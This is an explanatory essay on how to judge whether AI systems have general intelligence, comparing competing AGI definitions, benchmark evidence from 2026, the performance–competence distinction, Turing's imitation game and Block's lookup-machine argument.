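# Conceptual distinctions for judging whether AI systems have general intelligence

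## The question and the terms needed to ask it

General intelligence is cognitive ability that extends across many kinds of task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system that has it, though people disagree about what more the label should require. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that current large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, already have human-level intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Replies followed in the same journal. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of one reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted that the models score highly on tests and have produced some correct proofs of open mathematical problems, but denied that this amounts to general intelligence. Vannacci, in *AI and the human mind* (2026), objected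 that the known workings of the models already explain their behaviour. People who largely agree on what the systems do therefore reach opposite conclusions, which suggests that they differ over what general intelligence is or what counts as evidence for it. But some of the disagreement is about what the systems can do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also held that the models falter on long tasks and in unfamiliar conditions, and measurements could show that to be wrong.

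### Three questions

The question "Is this system generally intelligent?" mixes three questions: what general intelligence is, how anyone could tell that a system has it, and how much of it the system has. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) calls the first question metaphysical and the second epistemological, and complains that Chen and colleagues make no serious attempt to answer either.

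Feser uses gold as an example. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that a nugget is gold, because an imitation would fit it too. A better definition identifies what makes something gold (in modern chemistry, atomic number 79), and an assay then establishes whether the nugget qualifies. The example can be extended to amount, since jewellers measure in carats how much of an alloy is gold. This measure makes sense only because gold is one substance that an alloy can contain more or less of. It is disputed whether general intelligence is likewise one thing that a system can have more or less of.

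Feser's claim that detecting intelligence presupposes a serious definition of it seems too strong. People told gold from pyrite for thousands of years before anyone had heard of protons, and chemists learned what gold is by studying samples that everyone already agreed were gold. Chen and colleagues take roughly this approach. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on a philosophy site, quotes them as starting from clear cases (people have general intelligence, a pocket calculator doesn't, however good its arithmetic) and conceding that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But this method works best for samples that resemble the agreed cases in most respects. A language model resembles people in what it writes but hardly at all in how it acquired that ability, so the lack of a definition does make it harder to judge whether a language model has general intelligence.

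The question of amount needs a comparison, and "human level" could mean several. An average adult, a specialist and the best living mathematician are all human. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the argument, lists three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
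- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They credit current models with the Turing-test and expert levels, and they don't require the superhuman level, since few humans reach it. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers at Leiter Reports, thought that someone could reasonably set the bar at peak human intelligence, which the models haven't reached. The two sides could both be right about what the models can do, because they set the bar at different levels.

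Some critics reject the scale altogether. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply to the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so an AI system may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, denying that general intelligence exists in people or machines. On Gopnik's view, different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If that's right, the question of how much general intelligence something has has no single answer for people or machines.

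### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the values to make that token slightly more probable. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes LLMs by the prediction stage alone. That description is accurate about the first training objective, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the network that lets it predict well. Many models now called language models also take in images and computer code.

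An agent acts, observes what its action did, and adapts. The relevant kind here is the agentic LLM, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary code that wraps around the model and controls how it runs. The model only produces output, and the harness turns that output into action. If someone asks such an agent to fix a bug, the harness puts the request and the relevant files into a prompt. The model writes a command to run the program's tests, and the harness executes it and pastes the error message into the next prompt. The model then proposes a change, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

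This makes it less obvious what "it" refers to in "is it intelligent?" One commenter at Leiter Reports argued that nothing in nature separates one version of a model from the next, or one conversation from another, so perhaps there is no single thing that could be intelligent. Another participant replied that LLMs do exist. We can leave the metaphysical question for later, but a practical version needs an answer now, because the same model may succeed with one harness and fail with another. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers unreliably becomes reliable once the harness gives it a calculator, so a claim about ability has to specify both the model and the harness.

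A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists several standard ones, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). Researchers test models on several benchmarks and take the results as evidence for or against generality.

A newer benchmark, SpireClimb, has models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire, clicking on the screen for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at base difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting. Top human players win an estimated 85% at the hardest setting. Both figures for Astra are correct, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

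### Consciousness and autonomy

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, define sentience as the capacity for subjective experience, including pleasure and distress. They use "consciousness" more broadly, to cover both experience and the kind of access that makes information available for reasoning and report. The definition of general intelligence concerns what a system can work out and mentions neither sentience nor consciousness. Philosophers sometimes imagine a "zombie", a being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. The zombie counts against machine intelligence only for someone who already believes that intelligence requires experience. Subasioglu and Subasioglu firmly criticize performance-based definitions of AGI, but even they decline to base their criticism on the zombie argument.

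People conflate intelligence with consciousness partly out of moral concern. Another Leiter Reports commenter suggested that people care about "human intelligence" in machines largely because they need to decide whether the machines are moral patients, beings whose interests count. But sentience seems more relevant to that decision, since a mouse can suffer even though it can't do algebra. Defining intelligence and consciousness separately doesn't prove that one can exist without the other. Some abilities may depend on conscious access, but we couldn't discover this if our definition of intelligence already assumed it.

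Autonomy, in the sense of setting one's own goals, is harder to separate from general intelligence. Chen and colleagues concede that present models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. They argue that such an oracle would still be intelligent. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thought this argument was much too quick. He wrote that it is at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise count autonomous goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for AGI.

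Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a test in which Ethan Mollick told Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to public projects before bidding opened. It then read the agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first alerts and wrote a marketing plan. Mollick stopped at a demonstration, so nobody knows whether the business would have worked. He supplied the final goal, and the model supplied the intermediate ones. A system that couldn't find intermediate goals would fail at most unfamiliar tasks, so Conner's condition looks right for intermediate goals. It looks much weaker for final goals, since an engineer who builds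 whatever the client orders is no less intelligent for it.

The way people and AI systems divide work can blur the distinction between authority and ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Setting priorities is partly a matter of authority, which a company may reserve for people however able its agents become. But judging which ideas are promising is an ability, and a system that does it badly has a gap in its intelligence regardless of who has authority over the research.

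### Human-like and human-level

Writers on AI often use "human-like" and "human-level" interchangeably. Subasioglu and Subasioglu define human-like intelligence as thinking by processes comparable to ours, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as we do. They call the two logically independent, so all four combinations are possible. An ordinary adult is both, and a thermostat is neither. A chess engine plays better than any human but isn't human-like, because it examines millions of positions a second, which no person does. A six-year-old who adds on her fingers is human-like but well below the adult level.

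A difference in process is therefore not in itself a shortfall in attainment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same classifications as the people using different criteria, which by itself bears only on likeness. But the models also tended to give confident verdicts where the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment. This difference bears on level, because overconfidence is poor judgment whatever process produces it.

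Process can still be evidence despite this logical independence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued at Daily Nous that knowing an answer came from an unaided human brain should affect what one infers from the answer. One can accept that and still hold that a system could reach human level through a process very unlike a human's.

"Human-level" does use people as the standard of comparison, and someone has to choose which human tasks count. Daniel Story, in the same thread, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence in terms of the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. They could reply that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task. But that reply depends largely on what "cognitive" means, and Feser complains that they never explain it.

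### Where systems stand in December 2026

The best models now prove theorems that had long been open and complete substantial pieces of technical work alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. Their judgment is weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Their technical work is uneven too. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, succeeding 79%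 of the time at checking training runs but failing 75% of the time at complex inference coding (the code that runs finished models). Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that none reliably met its standards; the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and fell short at designing experiments and interpreting results. Mollick had Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and found no major errors in work that would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, the second was childish, and the model noticed neither fault until Mollick complained. Mollick called the system "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, meaning that it is at expert level in many things and well behind people in others. The definition of AGI he used covers only intellectual work at a computer, not the physical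 world or dealings with other people.

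## Competing definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" has two independent origins. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the first to Mark Gubrud. In 1997 Gubrud used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". He wrote that such systems could be used "in essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Few people noticed, and in 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Goertzel's circle wanted a new name because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover chess programs and spam filters.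 Around 2005 Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that the term had already been used.

Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 book described AGI as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and master "new problems that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Unlike Gubrud, who took the human brain as the standard, Goertzel and Pennachin set no human standard but required autonomy and learning. A machine with the mind of a bright ten-year-old could satisfy their definition but fail Gubrud's. Goertzel still holds this view. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes him calling the human level "an arbitrary point".

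### Five families of definition

The most common definitions today require a system to match human cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues describe AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and turns it into a percentage score. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) objects that "human-level" alone doesn't specify which humans are meant. A definition can specify the comparison group, however, and Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

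OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that economic value isn't a cognitive property. A machine may replace a worker because it is cheap, and some difficult thinking has no market. Supporters can reply that people care about AGI in large part because of its effect on work. The requirement that systems be "highly autonomous" also makes the charter's standard harder to meet than it may look. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work alone for about twelve hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. The same article describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months.

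Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition doesn't mention humans, so it can apply to animals and to machines far more intelligent than humans. But it treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so deciding whether a system is AGI also requires a threshold.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. On this view, a high score may show only that the system was trained extensively. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, made a similar complaint about current models, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet and would learn better than people do after reading far less.

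The oldest standard is passing as human in conversation, which comes from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Turing offered the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, but later writers treated it as a definition of general intelligence. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which the judge can design any experience for the machine and doesn't reveal it in advance. This makes it harder for developers to prepare a system for the test.

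### Levels of AGI

All five families run into trouble when someone asks for a single dividing line. *Levels of AGI* (2023), also from Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions and replaces the line with a grid. One side of the grid is depth, meaning how well a system performs compared with people. The rungs are:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
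- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at or above the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

The other dimension is breadth, which is either narrow or general. A chess engine is superhuman but narrow. A general system qualifies for a performance level by reaching it on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks. Autonomy has a separate scale.

The grid helps clarify some disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. He concludes that AGI arrived with those models. *Levels of AGI* rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" and described the next level, Competent, as closer to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. So Agüera y Arcas and a sceptic could agree about where a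 model belongs on the grid and disagree only about which level should be called AGI.

The DeepMind levels help less with systems whose abilities are uneven. Suppose one system beats the median skilled adult at 60% of cognitive tasks and does very badly at the rest, while another is slightly above the median at everything. Both could qualify as Competent, though most people would trust only the second with an unfamiliar job. The DeepMind researchers also described what a good set of tests would need but didn't supply one, so two evaluators could choose different tasks and place the same system at different levels.

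### One system, opposite verdicts

The table applies each definition to the strongest systems of late 2026. Much of the evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

| Definition | Do the strongest systems meet it? | What evidence would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human cognitive abilities | Yes, if expert-level results in many fields are enough; not shown, if every ability must reach the human level | Unpublished tests of each ability, which the systems and a representative sample of adults take under the same conditions |
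| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Probably not, since they still fail many tasks that take a person a few hours | The share of work in each occupation that they complete alone, reliably and better than the people who now do it |
| Achieving goals in many environments | To a considerable degree in software and games, but the definition has no pass mark | Success rates across environments that someone chose before the test, and an agreed pass mark |
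| Learning new skills efficiently | Yes, on some new games, counting only the moves they make; probably not, if their training counts as experience | Results on new kinds of task, with a count of all the experience behind them |
| Passing as human in conversation | Probably yes in short typed chats; less clear under long expert questioning | Long conversations in which judges don't know whether they are talking to a person |
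| Competent rung of *Levels of AGI* | Plausibly, depending on which tasks count | Rankings against skilled adults on an agreed list of cognitive tasks |

The mixed answers in the table match what people said about Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

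Even definitions based on learning efficiency can give opposite answers about the same system. ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in Chollet's series, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. Astra learned efficiently if we count only what it used after the game began. Bach would also count the text and computing power used in training, and by that measure Astra is far less efficient than a child.

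Aguilera Briones's paper, which appeared in June 2026, is a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It doesn't offer another definition. It rates existing ones low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Testability: could competent judges agree on whether a system had passed?
- Generality: does a system have to succeed across a range of areas fixed in advance, or in conditions it wasn't prepared for?
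- Autonomy: is it clear whether a system must set its own goals?
- Comparison: is it clear which people, or what other standard, the system has to match?
- Stability: does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote a definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate because a financial interest doesn't make a definition false. The framework also has no total score, since a total would hide the differences the framework is meant to show. The psychometric standard of *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's definition did best, each with three high ratings and two partial ones. OpenAI's charter was rated partial on everything. The popular idea that AGI means beating people at cognitive tasks did worst, with four low ratings, mainly because whoever makes the claim can pick the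 tasks and the people.

Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to a deliberately simplified argument that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The conclusion can follow if AGI means superior performance on chosen tasks. The systems did not meet the psychometric standard, which requires parity across the whole range of abilities, because they had serious gaps, especially in long-term memory. They also did not meet Chollet's definition, and they ranked as "Emerging" under *Levels of AGI*. The economic definition could not settle the question without evidence that machines were replacing labour broadly. The argument sounds strong because "a well-educated adult" suggests an all-round standard, but the evidence covers only the tasks where the machines do well.

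The verdicts are dated because they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025. The "no" under Chollet's definition relied on a contest whose best entry scored 24% on an earlier ARC-AGI test, and Astra's results have superseded that evidence. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring alone, and concedes that nobody has checked whether other people would reach the same scores. The simplified argument is easier to fault than the best real one. It doesn't mention autonomy, whereas Chen and colleagues take a position on it and set out their tiers of evidence, so their case would probably score better on autonomy and comparison. A critic could still challenge it on generality by asking why their tasks are the right ones.

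Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could also reply that the strict definitions set the bar in the wrong place. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument, but it's an argument about which definition to use, and people should make it openly. The best definition may depend on the purpose. The framework's criteria suit public verdicts, such as those that trigger a regulation. Someone who wants early warning of danger might reasonably prefer a looser definition and put up with false alarms.

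### Why the disagreement persists

Aguilera Briones suggests that AGI may be what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Gallie's examples came from politics, art and religion. Competent speakers argue endlessly over what counts as democracy, for example, because calling something democratic both describes and praises it, and because people weigh the parts of democracy differently. "Intelligence" is also a term of praise and covers many abilities. If AGI is an essentially contested concept, more evidence about what AI systems can do won't end the argument on its own. Gallie also required people who use the concept in rival ways to recognize a shared exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition. The human mind looks like a reasonable candidate, since nearly everyone in the debate treats people as the clear case of general intelligence.

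The best reply is that the dispute may only concern borderline systems. A machine that learned new jobs as quickly as people, did nearly all of them better and had no large gaps would satisfy every family of definitions in the table. A few critics might still insist on consciousness or a human-like process, but most of today's disputes would no longer matter. Evidence could then settle much of what Gallie's account says it can't. People who use different definitions can still disagree about a system that already meets several of them, so Huxiu takes this idea too far when it argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because people would stop arguing if it had.

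A second diagnosis is that the competing definitions merely give the same term different meanings. Majumdar's position suggests this. He argues that a claim of AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Two people who specify these differently aren't contradicting each other, just as an American who says football is played with the hands isn't contradicting an Englishman who says it isn't.

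The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Some disagreement about AGI survives this test. Agüera y Arcas claims that mastering language opens the way to an open-ended range of other abilities in these models, although people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Bach thinks real intelligence would be far more compact. Both claims can be stated without the word "AGI", and experiments could provide evidence about both. The definitions also lead to predictions. If Chollet is right that efficiency matters most, systems that got their scores through massive practice should do badly when the tasks change in kind. Differences in stipulated definitions therefore explain why people talk past each other about Astra, but not all of their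 disagreement about it.

Each side also accuses the other of changing the criteria for AGI. Béchard, in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, writes that we "constantly move the targets for AGI", and Musser says that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, such as programs winning at chess and Go. The critics' best reply is that they changed only their test for general intelligence, not the concept. Someone who once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play grandmaster chess was wrong about chess. Once it was clear that chess programs could do nothing else, dropping chess as a test was sensible.

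People can give this reply after every success, so it's more convincing from those who say in advance what would change their minds. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, did this with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. AGI Society reports that they named ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warns that even a perfect score on it wouldn't prove AGI. This fits its stated aim of measuring progress in efficient learning, but it leaves open what would count as proof.

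Enthusiasts have made some definitions of AGI less demanding. According to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The later "coffee test" requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Many recent definitions leave out physical tasks. That change is easy to defend, since a person who can't move may be brilliant. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* is harder to defend, because its "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision, and most people would call a system limited to one domain narrow AI. The research firm set this standard before Astra appeared, so it didn't change its definition in response to Astra.

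The term has also come to mean something more demanding. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours. The people who set the old standard and the people who reject it are often different, so a change across a whole field isn't evidence that any particular person cheated. The accusation is fair when the same person or organization relaxes its own standard after seeing the results. OpenAI comes closest to doing this. Its charter's standard for AGI is systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Brockman didn't show that Astra meets it when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". However, Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

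### Contracts and marketing

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a term in the companies' partnership under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The term gave OpenAI a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft a reason to want it declared late. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI at first decided for itself whether it had reached AGI, despite its direct stake in the answer.

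The charter's wording is too vague to settle a dispute of that size. The Information reported in December 2024 that, according to documents, the companies had agreed on a financial test under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is much easier to check, but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow program could pass if it were good enough at trading shares, and cheap competitors could keep a generally intelligent system from earning enough to pass. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

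Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what depended on it. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, puts the share at 20%. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison reads it as the end of the clause. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, since the public terms include no explanation of the change and leave unclear whether the expert panel still has a role. But Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which supports Willison's reading.

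The end of the clause made it less risky for OpenAI to talk about AGI, because a loose remark could no longer start a dispute over Microsoft's rights. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI may as well use to its advantage. Companies can also gain from denying that they have reached AGI. Aguilera Briones observes that the economic definition lets the same firm tell investors that AGI is arriving and tell regulators that it is still some way off.

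## What behaviour can show about intelligence

People apply any definition of AGI mostly by looking at what a system does, which isn't always a good guide to what it can do. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the standard terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 called the underlying capacity competence and its expression on a particular occasion performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating in an exam, or know the subject but panic and perform badly.

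### How performance and competence come apart

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist, performed surprisingly well with almost no competence. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper on machine intelligence by the philosopher Ned Block, describes how the program worked. ELIZA looked for key words and ranked them, with "father" above "everybody". If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it picked one of its stock replies about fathers. If it found no key word, it might return to an earlier sentence that contained "my".

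Failures can mislead too. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Hu and Frank showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better, 1 or 2. They also checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The second method gave different and often better results. A model could evidently track subject-verb agreement and still be bad at answering questions about it.

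Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

Sometimes a model only needs more computation to answer correctly. Geiping and colleagues built one that can refine its internal state repeatedly before answering. They gave it a sentence in which someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks".

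Millière and Rathkopf call such influences auxiliary factors, and they use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related objection to all-or-nothing verdicts. Ullman had concluded that language models have no theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe) because they failed altered versions of standard tasks. That conclusion follows only if a system must have the ability either at the human level or not at all.

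Appeals to auxiliary factors could excuse any failure. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to that reply. But applying a familiar rule to an unfamiliar ordering seems very close to what an analogy test is supposed to measure.

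Under their criteria, a demand is auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. An experimenter can also supply what is thought to be missing and see whether the ability appears. If a model with a counting tool still fails the shuffled puzzles, counting wasn't the problem. This test works only if the aid doesn't replace the ability being tested, so a student taking an algebra test could be given pen and paper but not the answer key.

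### Turing's test and Block's machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to decide which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. According to Johnson, researchers found in March 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time and so identified it correctly only 27% of the time.

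Failing the imitation game shows little about whether a machine can think. As Turing recognised, a machine might think in its own way and fail to pass for a person, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow arithmetic. Turing thought success was much more informative, because the interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on the answers. He compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why its first line compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day.

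Turing also answered the objection that behaviour could never prove thought. He wrote that we have no direct access to other people's thoughts either, and that we follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, takes Turing to have made behaviour a sufficient criterion for thinking. That reading may be too strong, because Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that his question wasn't the same as whether machines think, only near enough for his purposes.

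Block wanted to refute the stronger view, and he first improved it. The original test depends on human judges, who may be gullible or prejudiced. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine with that capacity and no intelligence:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words that anyone can type in an hour.
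2. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line.
3. The interrogator types again. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one and prints its fourth line, and so on.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so any brilliance in his games comes from the grandmasters.

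Block accepts that intelligent beings could work differently from us. He imagines Martians who publish in our journals and enjoy our films but whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His lookup machine example rules out one way of producing sensible replies as intelligent, but leaves many others open.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious gap is that it couldn't discuss this morning's news. Block had anticipated this example, noting that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss the news either and that the programmers could choose to imitate one.

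A more familiar objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

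The possibility of a lookup machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but a weak objection to using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Forgers could have produced every surviving document from ancient Rome, yet historians still use the documents to learn about Rome. They need only show that mass forgery is a bad explanation. Someone who infers intelligence from behaviour can reject the lookup machine on the same grounds, but must also rule out more realistic alternative explanations.

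### The argument of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues make an inference of this kind in their *Nature* article. From the passages that Daily Nous quotes and the university's account, their argument runs as follows:

1. People are the paradigm of general intelligence.
2. We attribute general intelligence to other people on the basis of their behaviour.
3. Fairness requires the same standard for machines.
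4. Current language models meet that standard at the Turing-test and expert levels.

They conclude that current models have general intelligence. Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version of his reply, describes the reasoning as inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. This answers Patrick Lin's worry at Daily Nous that the argument depends on behaviourism, because it treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than as intelligence itself, just as a doctor treats a fever as evidence of an infection.

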